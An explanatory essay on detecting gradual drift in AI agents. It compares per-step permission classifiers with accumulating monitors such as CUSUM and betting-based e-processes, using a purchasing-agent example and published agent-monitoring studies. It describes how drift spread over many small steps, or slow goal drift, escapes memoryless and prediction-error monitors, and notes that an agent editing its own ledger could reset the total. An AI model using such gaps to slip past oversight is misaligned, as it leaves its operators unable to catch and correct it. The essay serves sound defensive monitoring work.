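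A published rate also depends on which actions it counts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a second agent reviews only the actions that would leave it. In an illustrative snapshot from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the agent took 10,000 actions. The reviewer examined 720 of them and denied 7, which is about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Over 400 actions, the chance of at least one denial is 98% at the first rate and 24% at the second. Only three of the seven denials made the agent stop and ask the user, so a session of 400 actions would have about an 11% chance of such an interruption.

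False-alarm rates change even more with the kind of work. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 operations tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The requests often left the permitted targets unclear. Claude Code's classifier blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%) and 11 of 24 unauthorised ones (46%), a difference that could be due to chance. On tasks that tested resistance to planted instructions, it blocked about 12% of authorised actions. An earlier test of ambiguous requests, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a false-alarm rate of 31.9% on the actions that reached the classifier, similar to the 37% above.

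These tests are deliberately hard, so they don't contradict the 0.4% from everyday use, but they do show that an operator needs to recheck a threshold before using it on a different workload. They also suggest that stating the agent's permissions in the classifier's input works better than moving the threshold. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating exactly which objects the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's false blocks fell from 42% to 2% and its misses from 67% to 8%. The classifier's input had usually lacked the rule that separated permitted from forbidden actions, and moving the threshold can't make up for that.

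Both companies also count denials. Claude Code has a limit of twenty per session. If 0.4% of checked actions were denied, an agent would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions, or 2,500 if drift doubled the rate. Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. At a denial rate of 1% or 2%, ten in fifty would practically never happen by chance. These limits can stop an agent that keeps retrying something forbidden, but a slight, steady rise in doubtful actions would rarely trigger them.

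Counting flags from Claude Code's first stage could work better, since that stage flags more actions than the final verdict blocks. If the classifier's judgments behaved like the normally distributed scores in the purchasing example, first-stage flags, at a rate of 8.5%, would preserve about 31% of the information about drift, compared with 3.5% for final blocks, at a rate of 0.4%. But no published test shows that the first stage responds to drift. Its flags would also miss many small code changes, because Claude Code approves most edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, such edits made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything. And each kind of work would need its own healthy rate, because moving from everyday coding to vague operations requests changes the false-block rate far more than drift that doubled it would.

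## What a check without memory cannot tell apart

The detection rates so far depend on how the agent's prices scatter and on how many false alarms the company will accept. But the per-step check also has a weakness that depends on neither, and it would remain even if the check judged every order perfectly.

### Why allowing one large order means allowing two

A memoryless check ignores earlier steps, so it always gives the same result for the same step. It therefore amounts to a set A of allowed steps, and a trajectory passes exactly when all of its steps are in A. The argument is the same whether a simple rule defines A, such as "no more than €40.50 over target", or a language model decides case by case which steps are allowed.

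Suppose the company wants a check that passes every 400-order trajectory ending no more than €1,000 over target and flags all the others. A trajectory with one order €600 over and 399 on target is acceptable, so the check has to pass it, and A must contain both kinds of order. A trajectory with two orders €600 over and 398 on target contains only those same kinds of order, so the check passes it too, although it ends €1,200 over. Any A that passes the first trajectory also passes the second, so no memoryless check can do what the company wants.

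The same reasoning applies to slow drift. An order €3 over target is harmless when the other orders in the trajectory are on target, so A has to contain it. The check then passes 400 such orders, which together cost €1,200 too much.

A check without memory has the same problem when its verdicts are random. Language-model judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same input, so each step has a probability of passing instead of a fixed verdict. If this variation is independent from step to step, a judge that passes the trajectory with one €600 order at least 99% of the time will pass the trajectory with two such orders at least 98% of the time.

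Giving the check each order's number doesn't help either. The allowed set can then vary by position, but the company would accept a single €600 excess at either order 100 or order 300. The check must therefore allow the excess at both positions, so it passes a trajectory that contains both excesses.

A check that sees only a short window of recent steps fails in the same way. A five-step window, like the one in SafeHarness, never contains both order 100 and order 300, so every window looks like one from an acceptable trajectory. If the two expensive orders are the first and the last, only a window covering all 400 orders will contain both.

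### Trends depend on order

Suppose an agent's overspend rises evenly over 400 orders, from nothing on the first to €5 on the last. The agent ends about €1,000 over target, as it would with a constant overspend of €2.50 per order. But if the rise continues, the next 400 orders will cost an extra €3,000 instead of €1,000, so the company would want to know about the rise.

Shuffling the 400 orders removes the trend but doesn't change a memoryless check's result for any of them. The check therefore flags the rising trajectory only if it also flags the shuffled one.

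Numbering the orders makes no difference here either. If a check without memory passes two orders that are each €1 over, and also passes two that are each €2 over, it must also pass an order €1 over followed by one €2 over.

The final sum can't reveal a trend either, since rearranging the numbers doesn't change their total. To detect a trend, a monitor has to treat early and late orders differently, for example by comparing the average of the first 200 with the average of the last 200.

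### The cap that guarantees the total

A memoryless check can still guarantee that the total stays within tolerance, but it will also block a lot of acceptable work. The agent could repeat any allowed order 400 times, so no allowed order may exceed its target by more than €1,000 / 400 = €2.50. In general, to keep the total over *n* steps within a tolerance B, a memoryless check must cap each step at B/*n* or less. If the cap varies by position, the caps must average no more than B/*n*.

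A healthy agent goes more than €2.50 over target on about 40% of its orders, and the drifting agent does so on 50%. The cap would therefore block about 160 orders in an average healthy trajectory, and a healthy trajectory has practically no chance of avoiding a block. The cap is so strict because it treats each order as though the other 399 will be just as expensive, and it doesn't let orders that come in under target offset those that go over.

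Longer tasks need a lower cap. With the same tolerance over 4,000 orders, the cap would fall to 25 cents. If the task had no fixed length, the only safe cap would be zero, which would block half of all healthy orders.

Such a cap can still be practical when a refusal does little harm. If the agent could request a fresh quote with the same scatter after each refusal, it would need about 1.7 quotes per order, and its purchases would average €6.46 *under* target. But if the only supplier of a part charges €8 more than the target, asking again won't get a cheaper quote.

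### What monitors can enforce

In computer security, Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*. An execution that breaks a safety property does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The overspending limit is a safety property if the company applies it at every order, so that a trajectory that goes €1,200 over has broken the limit even if it later recovers. Applying the limit this way will rarely stop a healthy agent, because its running total is very unlikely to reach €1,000 at any point.

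Schneider also noted that a monitor can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, though it may then stop executions that obey the original rule. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything. The €2.50 cap is one of these stricter rules.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents. A gate decides on each action before the agent carries it out. It is *sound* if it never lets a violation through and *transparent* if it never interferes with a compliant trajectory. The €2.50 cap is sound but far from transparent, while the €40.50 threshold leaves 99% of healthy trajectories alone but isn't sound.

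Ray proves that a gate can have both properties only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which histories still comply. In one of Ray's examples, a payments assistant has a daily limit on the amount it may transfer to each recipient. The gate needs a counter for each recipient and day, and it allows a transfer only if the new total stays within the limit. Registers that can only store and compare values are not enough, because they can't count. With only those registers, a gate could store every recipient's name and still let the assistant exceed the limit.

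Even with memory, a gate can't enforce every rule. Ray's example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate can never determine that the confirmation won't come, and it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked monitors by the information they keep, from none to the full history. In between, Fong studied monitors that record which actions have occurred but not their order. These monitors can enforce the "Chinese Wall" policy, which stops a consultant who has seen one company's data from opening a competitor's.

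Fong proved that these monitors are weaker than monitors that keep the full history. The proof uses a policy that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. The monitor stores the same set after *ab* as after *ba* and must allow the same continuations after both, so it also accepts the forbidden sequence *abdc*.

Remembering the set of past actions isn't enough to enforce a budget either. The company can afford two orders that are each €400 over target, but not three. The monitor's memory is the same after one such order as after two, so if it allows the second, it also allows the third.

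### A memoryless check is not blind to drift

The impossibility proof rules out only a perfect separation between acceptable and unacceptable totals. A check without memory can still give some indication of drift, because a drifting agent exceeds any threshold more often than a healthy one.

For the purchasing agent, any memoryless rule can flag drifting trajectories at most about 28 percentage points more often than healthy ones. A threshold near €30 comes closest to that limit. The test on the final sum, by contrast, achieves a gap of almost 99 points.

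Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore go too far when they write that per-step evaluation "fundamentally cannot detect safety drift", meaning harmful combinations of steps. In their experiment, a language-model judge with no memory of earlier steps flagged 20 of 38 violating trajectories and 13 of 34 safe ones. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the judge may have detected real signs of a violation, since an email containing raw customer data can look suspicious even to someone who doesn't know where the data came from.

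The missing memory can come from a person or program that counts the flags, or from a chart. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* describes a 2026 interface that scores a chatbot's behaviour after every turn and plots the scores so the user can see whether they are rising.

### When the current step shows the accumulated total

The proof also assumes that the check receives the same input for the first and second €600 orders. If each order form showed the overspend so far, the first would show €0 and the second €600. A check could then add the new order to that figure and enforce the €1,000 limit exactly, without storing anything itself.

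Fong pointed out that how much a monitor has to remember depends on what each event contains. If every event includes its position in the sequence, a monitor that keeps only the set of past events can reconstruct the full history.

Memoryless designs can therefore make sense when the current state contains enough information. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields, which are filters on an agent's actions, in Markov decision processes. In these models, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A memoryless shield decides using only the state and the proposed behaviour. Its decision to allow an action in a given state applies however the agent got there, so the shield needs less experience to cover new situations.

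In the purchasing example, though, the check's memory is the figure on the order form, so the check depends on that figure being accurate. A bank balance shows how much the agent has spent, but someone must also add up the target prices to detect overspending. An agent that pays from several accounts can exceed the limit without any single balance showing it. If the agent can edit the spreadsheet that holds the total, it can also reset that total, by accident or on purpose.

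Some harm builds up visibly in what the agent is working on, as when many small edits make a code file harder to follow. Other harm can't be seen in the current step. An agent that reveals a different customer's details in each of 400 emails may have disclosed a whole database, but the last email looks no different from the first.

### When the model's activations carry the history

A language model computes its activations from everything in its input, including earlier turns, so a probe that reads only the latest activations might detect something that has built up over a conversation.

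In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the average activations of three open models while each played characters from a list of 275, such as a pirate or a hermit, and while each behaved as its usual assistant self. The "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average character to the usual assistant. They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and measured where each response fell on the axis. The models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations, but ended up much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A check with a fixed threshold could flag those later, more distant responses without storing any earlier readings.

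However, the position seems to reflect the latest message more than an accumulated total. The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the next response fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but it predicted the change from the previous response poorly (R² of 0.10). If each message had added to a running total, it should have predicted the change better than the position. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the user's messages depend on the conversation so far. The messages in therapy conversations also differ throughout from those in coding conversations, which may partly explain why they predicted the position well.

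The position does matter for safety. In one of the models, the further a first response was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful request on the next turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention that needs no memory of its own, which moved the activations back up to a fixed point on the axis whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful responses to prompts that used role-play to get around the models' training by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on the study's benchmarks.

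The intervention can work at each moment separately because the risk depends on the model's current position, whereas the harm from overspending depends on the total. The axis also doesn't measure overspending, since an agent could overspend by €2.50 an order while remaining a normal assistant. To enforce the budget, a probe would need activations that accurately represented the total overspend, and the agent's input would have to retain enough of the earlier orders to calculate it.

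The impossibility result therefore applies only when nothing in the whole system keeps a running total of the deviations. The check itself doesn't have to keep one if a ledger, the model's activations or a person does. A classifier that receives the agent's full history isn't memoryless, so the proof doesn't apply to it, although it may still be bad at adding up small deviations.

### How much memory is enough

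Enforcing the budget exactly takes very little storage. Eighteen bits, just over two bytes, can represent every total from €1,000 under target to €1,000 over, to the nearest cent. An exact monitor needs a separate state for each of these totals, because if the totals of two histories differ by one cent, some next order would take one of them over the limit but not the other. Schneider noted that a rule about the sum of all past values can require a variable that grows without bound, but saw no sign that real security policies needed much storage.

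Deciding whether an agent is drifting can take even less memory, given enough time. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the minimum for an observer who sees an endless series of independent observations from one of two known sources and has to say which source it is. The observer's memory has *m* states. After each observation, a fixed rule chooses the next state from the current state and the new observation, possibly with some randomness. The observer's guess depends only on the state. If both sources are equally likely at the start, the lowest possible error rate in the long run is

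P* = 1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

Here γ is the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can produce, divided by the smallest.

To apply this to the purchasing agent, treat each order as a coin toss that records only whether the price was above target. This happens on half of a healthy agent's orders and about 60% of a drifting agent's. An order above target has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and any other order has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so γ is 1.5. The formula then gives these error rates:

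| Memory | States | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 1 bit | 2 | 45% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 35% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 19% |
| 4 bits | 16 | 4.6% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.2% |

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, describe a machine that comes arbitrarily close to these limits. It is like a ladder with *m* rungs, and it moves up one rung after an order above target and down one after any other order. When the agent is drifting, upward moves are 1.5 times as common as downward ones. Getting from the bottom to the top takes *m* − 1 moves, so the ratio of time spent at the top to time spent at the bottom is 1.5^(m−1) times what it is for a healthy agent.

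The machine also uses random numbers so that it rarely leaves the top or bottom rung, and it therefore spends nearly all its time at one end or the other. Its designer can adjust how likely it is to leave each end so that the two kinds of error are equally common. With 24 rungs, the machine spends about 106 times as long at the bottom as at the top if the agent is healthy, and the reverse if it is drifting, which gives an error rate of just under 1%.

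Rare drift requires more memory. For starting probabilities π₀ and π₁, Hellman and Cover's general formula is

P* = [2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1),

provided that γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the odds in favour of the likelier source. If only one agent in 1,000 drifts, those odds are 999 to 1, and the condition requires at least 19 states. With fewer, the observer can do no better than always to answer "healthy".

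These limits allow the observer unlimited time, so some very slow methods look good. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) analyses a machine that uses no randomness and waits for a long run of identical results. For the purchasing agent, such a machine could output "drifting" if 29 orders in a row were above target before 22 in a row were not, and "healthy" if the run of 22 came first. It needs 52 states, or less than six bits of memory, and keeps both kinds of error below 1%, but it would typically take seven or eight million orders to reach a result.

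Recording the exact prices makes the formula even more misleading. With normally distributed prices, an extreme enough order can provide any amount of evidence, so γ is infinite and two states are enough in theory. But to get the error down to 1%, the machine would have to wait for an order about €185 over target before switching its answer to "drifting". That is more than 18 standard deviations above the healthy average, so in practice the company would never see such an order.

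The run-counting machine needs about twice as many states as the randomised ladder, which amounts to one extra bit of memory. Avoiding randomness can require far more. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states, there are problems on which a deterministic machine with that many states does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any one problem, a deterministic machine needs at most a fixed number of extra bits.

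A clock also counts as memory. According to the 2023 survey by Berg and colleagues, an observer with a clock can make the long-run error as small as desired with only three states, not including the clock's own. But a clock needs nine bits to count 400 orders.

A company with only 400 orders can't wait for rare events, but it can count the orders above target. With an alarm at 224, as before, the count takes 225 states, which fit in eight bits. If the monitor must also track when the trajectory ends, the bounds from Berg and colleagues imply that it needs between about 15,000 and 90,000 states, which still fit in 17 bits.

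What the monitor stores matters more than how much. A complete record of the last five orders could take up thousands of bits, but the best possible guess from those five prices would be right only about 61% of the time, compared with 55% for a single price. The memory that Dhodapkar and Pishori gave their monitor has 60 states, or just under six bits. It records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. That works for data leaks, because once an agent has read a password, later steps don't change that fact. But these categories stay the same however many times the agent repeats the same kind of purchase, so the monitor would also have to add up the prices to detect overspending.

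## Monitors that keep a running total

The test on the final sum catches almost every drifting trajectory, but only after order 400, when the drifting agent has overspent by an expected €1,000. To stop the agent sooner, the company needs a monitor that can raise an alarm after any order, based on the evidence so far. The monitor should also work when drift begins late, for instance because a supplier's new catalogue changes the agent's behaviour at order 1,000.

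### CUSUM step by step

Factories faced this problem before AI agents did. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, which plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. This is a per-step check, since, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection*, the result depends only on the current measurement. They add that the chart can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the measurements instead, a method called *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum".

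After each order, CUSUM adds the new deviation to a running total and subtracts a fixed *allowance* k. If the result is negative, the total becomes zero:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold h. For the purchasing agent, the natural allowance is €1.25, halfway between the healthy average of €0 and the drifting average of €2.50. The running total then tends to fall by €1.25 an order when the agent is healthy and to rise by €1.25 when it drifts. Eight orders might go like this:

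| Order | Deviation | After the allowance | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +€4 | +€2.75 | €4 | €2.75 |
| 2 | −€9 | −€10.25 | −€5 | €0 |
| 3 | +€12 | +€10.75 | €7 | €10.75 |
| 4 | +€3 | +€1.75 | €10 | €12.50 |
| 5 | −€2 | −€3.25 | €8 | €9.25 |
| 6 | +€15 | +€13.75 | €23 | €23.00 |
| 7 | +€6 | +€4.75 | €29 | €27.75 |
| 8 | −€5 | −€6.25 | €24 | €21.50 |

At order 2 the total would have fallen to −€7.50, so CUSUM sets it to zero. Without this rule, the total would stand at about −€1,250 after 1,000 healthy orders, and an agent that then began to drift could place another 1,000 orders before the total got back to zero.

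The euro total also measures the evidence for drift. An order's log-likelihood ratio was 0.025 × (x − 1.25), so multiplying the CUSUM by 0.025 gives the log-likelihood ratio accumulated since the total was last zero. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that this equals the largest value from any starting point. In effect, CUSUM tries every order at which drift could have begun and keeps the strongest evidence for it, while storing only one number. When it raises an alarm, the last order at which the total was zero is also a reasonable guess at when the drift started, so an auditor can begin reading there.

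### 196 orders against 14,000

The usual measure of such a monitor is its *average run length*, the mean number of steps before it raises an alarm. The company wants a long average run length on healthy behaviour and a short one on drift. An average of 40,000 healthy orders between false alarms corresponds to the usual limit of about a 1% chance of a false alarm per 400-order trajectory.

David Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) recommends for its simplicity, gives both run lengths:

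average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²).

Here Δ is the average change in the running total per order, in standard deviations, and b is the threshold in standard deviations plus 1.166. The 1.166 corrects for jumps that carry the total past its limits instead of exactly onto them. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small shifts, and this shift is small.

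For the healthy agent, Δ is −0.125. Setting the run length to 40,000 gives b = 28.55, so the threshold is 27.4 standard deviations, or €274. For the drifting agent, Δ is +0.125, and the same b gives an average of 196 orders before the alarm. By then the agent has overspent by about €490, roughly half the tolerance. The overspend is larger than the €274 threshold because the monitor subtracts an allowance of €1.25 at every order.

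A per-step check with the same budget can flag one healthy order in 40,000. It flags about one drifting order in 14,000, so its average delay is 14,000 orders, by which time the agent has overspent by €35,000. The size of the advantage depends on the size of the drift:

| Overspend per order | CUSUM alarms after | Total by then | Per-step check alarms after | Total by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
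| €1 | 1,390 orders | €1,390 | 26,000 orders | €26,000 |
| €2.50 | 196 | €490 | 14,000 | €35,000 |
| €5 | 73 | €360 | 5,300 | €26,500 |
| €10 | 32 | €320 | 890 | €8,900 |
| €30 | 10 | €300 | 7 | €210 |

At €30 an order, the per-step check becomes slightly faster. A single order €60 over target hardly moves CUSUM towards its threshold, so the company still needs a limit on individual orders.

These are averages, and the delay varies a good deal. In a 400-order trajectory, CUSUM catches about 96% of drifting agents before the end, compared with 99.6% for the test on the final sum, but it usually lets the company stop the agent with half the tolerance unused.

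### In what sense CUSUM is the best possible

Page wanted a method that factories could use easily and did not prove that it was optimal. The proof took another three decades. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Gary Lorden defined a way to compare monitors. Among all monitors that meet the same minimum average run length on healthy data, the best is the one with the shortest expected delay in the worst case. This was the first theory of its kind, according to the retrospective *Beyond boundaries* (2024). Lorden's worst case covers both when the change occurs and what the monitor observed before it, so a monitor can't rank well by being quick only after favorable observations.

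Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that under these rules no monitor has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, whatever the limit on false alarms.

Wang and Xie show that CUSUM's average delay in detecting drift is longest when the drift begins with the running total at zero. The average delay of 196 orders is therefore the worst case. If drift begins after a long healthy period, the total will often be somewhat above zero by chance, and the average delay is closer to 180 orders.

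The theorems assume that deviations are independent and that their distribution is known both before and after the change. They also depend on the monitor's goal. Wang and Xie note that Shewhart's chart can be optimal when the goal is to maximise the probability of detection rather than to minimise the average delay. This fits the earlier finding that a per-step check does best against sudden jumps.

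#### A formula that misleads here

Papers on change detection often give the shortest possible delay as ln(γ)/D, where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms and D is the average evidence from one step of drift, in natural-log units. For the purchasing agent, ln(γ) is 10.6 and D is half the square of 0.25, or 0.03125, so the formula gives 10.6 / 0.03125 = 339 orders.

CUSUM needs only 196, well below this supposed minimum. This is possible because the bound holds only as γ tends to infinity, and it leaves out constants that matter when each step carries little evidence. Wang and Xie prove that a CUSUM with threshold b on the log-likelihood scale averages at least e^b steps between false alarms. A designer who relied on this guarantee to get an average of 40,000 orders between false alarms would set b to ln(40,000) = 10.6. But the actual average at that threshold is about 1.7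 million orders, because without drift the total rarely gets far above zero when each order moves it so little. A threshold of 6.85, equivalent to the €274 above, is enough for 40,000.

### Drift slower than the allowance

An agent that overspends by €1 an order reaches the €1,000 tolerance at order 1,000, but the CUSUM above doesn't raise an alarm until about order 1,390 on average. Because €1 is less than the €1.25 allowance, the running total tends to fall even though the agent is drifting, and only an unusual run of expensive orders can raise it to the threshold. If the agent overspends by 50 cents an order, the alarm takes about 6,000 orders on average, and by then the overspend is nearly €3,000.

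Lowering the allowance to 50 cents helps the monitor catch slower drift, but the threshold has to rise to about €521 to keep the same false-alarm budget. The monitor then detects a drift of €1 after about 870 orders, before the tolerance is used up, but takes about 254 orders instead of 196 to detect the €2.50 drift. Choosing an allowance therefore means deciding the slowest drift worth catching.

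The company could also run both monitors side by side, which Wang and Xie list among the standard remedies for drift of unknown size. If each monitor gets half the false-alarm budget, the pair detects the €2.50 drift after about 219 orders and the €1 drift after about 1,000, which is barely in time. More complex methods estimate the size of the drift as they run. One searches a sliding window of recent steps for the starting point and drift size that best fit the data, but by Wang and Xie's rule the window would have to hold around 2,100 orders to work well against a drift of €1.

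Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate a shift of this relative size, a tenth of a standard deviation. The change can't be seen by eye in their plot of simulated data, but Albert Shiryaev's algorithm detects it about 500 samples after it occurs. The algorithm assumes a probability of change at each step and computes the probability that a change has already happened. In this example, the alarm sounds when that second probability reaches 80%, so up to one alarm in five could be false. A company that required 40,000 orders between false alarms could not expect detection this fast.

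Whichever monitor it chooses, the company can still enforce the €1,000 limit on the plain total, which works at any speed of drift but gives no early warning.

### Moving averages

Another common monitor is the *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA. After each order it computes

z_t = (1 − λ) z_(t−1) + λ x_t,

where λ is the weight of the newest order. Older orders fade gradually, so the monitor needs no reset and a late start to the drift does little harm. The average settles around the agent's current overspend per order and doesn't keep growing as a sum would.

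A moving average can therefore detect slow drift only if λ is small enough for its memory to extend over hundreds of orders. Textbooks suggest weights between about 0.05 and 0.3. At 0.05, a healthy agent's average has a standard deviation of €1.60, so an alarm set at four standard deviations would be at €6.40, far above the drifting agent's average of around €2.50. At 0.01, the same alarm would be at about €2.84, which the drifting agent's average will soon cross by chance.

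### Multiplying the evidence

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some operators would prefer an *e-process*, which limits the probability of *ever* raising one.

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) explain the idea as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of wealth and stakes all of it at every step against the claim that the system is healthy. The bets must be fair, meaning that the bettor's wealth can't grow on average if the claim is true, so a large gain is evidence that the claim is false.

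One of their examples is an agent moving along a line of cells, whose model predicts that an intended move succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet that multiplies a bettor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because even at 85% the average factor is 0.995. If a wind the model left out raises the success rate of moves to the right to 95%, the bettor's wealth grows by about 4.5% a move and passes 100 after roughly 100 such moves.

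For the purchasing agent the best bet is the likelihood ratio of each order. The bettor's wealth after *n* orders is

M_n = L_1 × L_2 × … × L_n, where L_t = e^(0.025 × (x_t − 1.25)).

If the agent is healthy, each factor averages exactly 1. The probability that wealth of this kind ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality*, which Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. If the alarm is set at 100, a healthy agent therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, whether it handles 400 orders or 4 million.

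Drift adds 0.03125 to the logarithm of the wealth at each order, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. With a small overshoot, the alarm comes after about 150 orders, when the agent has overspent by €375. The calculated delay is shorter than CUSUM's and the guarantee is stronger, but the calculation assumes that the agent drifts from its first order.

#### Drift that starts late

While the agent is healthy, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls by 0.03125 per order, so after 1,000 healthy orders the bettor has only about 3 parts in 100 trillion of the original stake. If drift starts then, it takes 1,000 orders to recover the stake and another 150 to reach 100, and the agent overspends by nearly €2,900 before the alarm. CUSUM needs at most 196 orders on average to raise an alarm, whenever the drift begins, because its running total never falls below zero.

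The remedy is to restart the bet. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bettor with one unit at every step and add up everyone's wealth. Whatever happened earlier, some bettor always began just as the drift did. For likelihood ratios the sum follows a simple rule,

R_t = (R_(t−1) + 1) × L_t,

which statisticians call the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Taking the largest bettor's wealth instead of the sum gives CUSUM again.

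On healthy behaviour, the expected combined wealth at any stopping point is no more than the expected number of steps, because each step adds one unit and fair bets add nothing on average. A monitor that stops when the combined wealth reaches 40,000 must therefore run for at least 40,000 steps on average on such behaviour, so the company can set the threshold at 40,000 without using Siegmund's approximation. This monitor would take a little over 200 orders to detect the €2.50 drift, nearly as fast as CUSUM. But because it restarts, the company loses the lifetime limit and has a limit on the average run length instead.

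#### Betting without knowing the distribution

To use the likelihood ratio, the company must know how a healthy agent's prices are distributed, and the earlier calculations showed how much this matters. A monitor based on betting can avoid this requirement. Cao and colleagues, who monitor a safety measure for robots and other physical systems, multiply the wealth by 1 + λδ at each step, where δ is the latest change in the measure and λ is a stake fixed in advance. In the purchasing example, the factor would be 1 + λx_t. The bet is fair whenever a healthy agent's expected deviation, given everything before it, is zero or less, even if the deviations aren't normal or independent.

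The factor must not become negative, so the company needs a limit on how far an order can fall below its target. If that limit is €100, λ can be as high as 0.01, and a bettor who uses this stake reaches 100 after about 235 orders of drift instead of 150. The slower detection is reasonable because the guarantee no longer depends on an estimated standard deviation. The guarantee still depends on accurate target prices, as does the test on the final sum.

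Shin and colleagues demonstrated their version on the points difference in every regular-season basketball game the Cleveland Cavaliers played from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to an average above +1. They assumed only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points, and required an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, between false alarms. The monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

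### An accumulating monitor on real agents

In all these calculations, the monitor receives a number that drift is known to raise. For most agents, someone has to construct that number first. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested what happens when it is constructed from an agent's observable behaviour.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs of agents built on three small open models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many of the runs, software injected a failure at a known step by making the agent repeat itself, breaking its tools, changing its goal or corrupting the material it was reading. For each step, the monitor received measurements of the output's content, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action taken.

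A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements, and the monitor's score is the prediction error. A separate CUSUM adds up the errors for each of the three kinds of measurement, and the alarm depends on the highest total. For comparison, Dubey used a memoryless monitor that computes how far a single step lies from the average healthy step, relative to the usual variation.

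The accumulating monitor caught 645 of 1,002 introduced failures and the memoryless one caught 429, while 300 escaped both. The accumulating monitor's lead in detection rate grew with the number of steps left after the failure began, from 9 percentage points with three or fewer to 14 with four to eight and 40 with nine or more. On two collections of short runs, a variant of the memoryless monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones more reliably (AUROC 0.848 against 0.777, and 0.665 against 0.556).

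We would expect this pattern if running totals need time to accumulate evidence, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation because the two monitors also score each step differently. Even without a running total, the recurrent network can use earlier steps, which the memoryless monitor can't do. In a separate simulation, Dubey found that taking the highest of several totals mattered more than the choice of network.

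#### Why slow drift still escaped

Dubey reports as a limitation that slow goal drift evaded every monitor based on the surprise of individual steps, including those that added up surprise across steps. Only a measure of the trajectory's self-consistency responded to the drift, and only weakly. Abrupt goal changes were much easier to detect, with detection rates of 66 to 86% on four of five collections.

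This happens because the CUSUM adds up prediction errors. When an agent moves away from its goal gradually, each step is easy to predict from the one before, so the errors stay normal and the total doesn't grow. A monitor that predicted the purchasing agent's next price from its recent prices would fail in the same way. After a few dozen orders, its baseline would have moved with the agent, so it would predict an overspend of €2.50 and its errors would average zero.

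#### Thresholds that did not transfer

Dubey's monitor also needed healthy runs from the exact system it was monitoring. Dubey calibrated it on one open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. It ranked runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.527) and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy ones. After recalibration on the second model, AUROC rose to 0.885. Refitting takes under two seconds, but an operator has to collect new healthy runs whenever the model or its settings change. This is a serious problem for a running total, because if a new model's ordinary scores are slightly higher than the old one's, the total rises steadily even when nothing has gone wrong.

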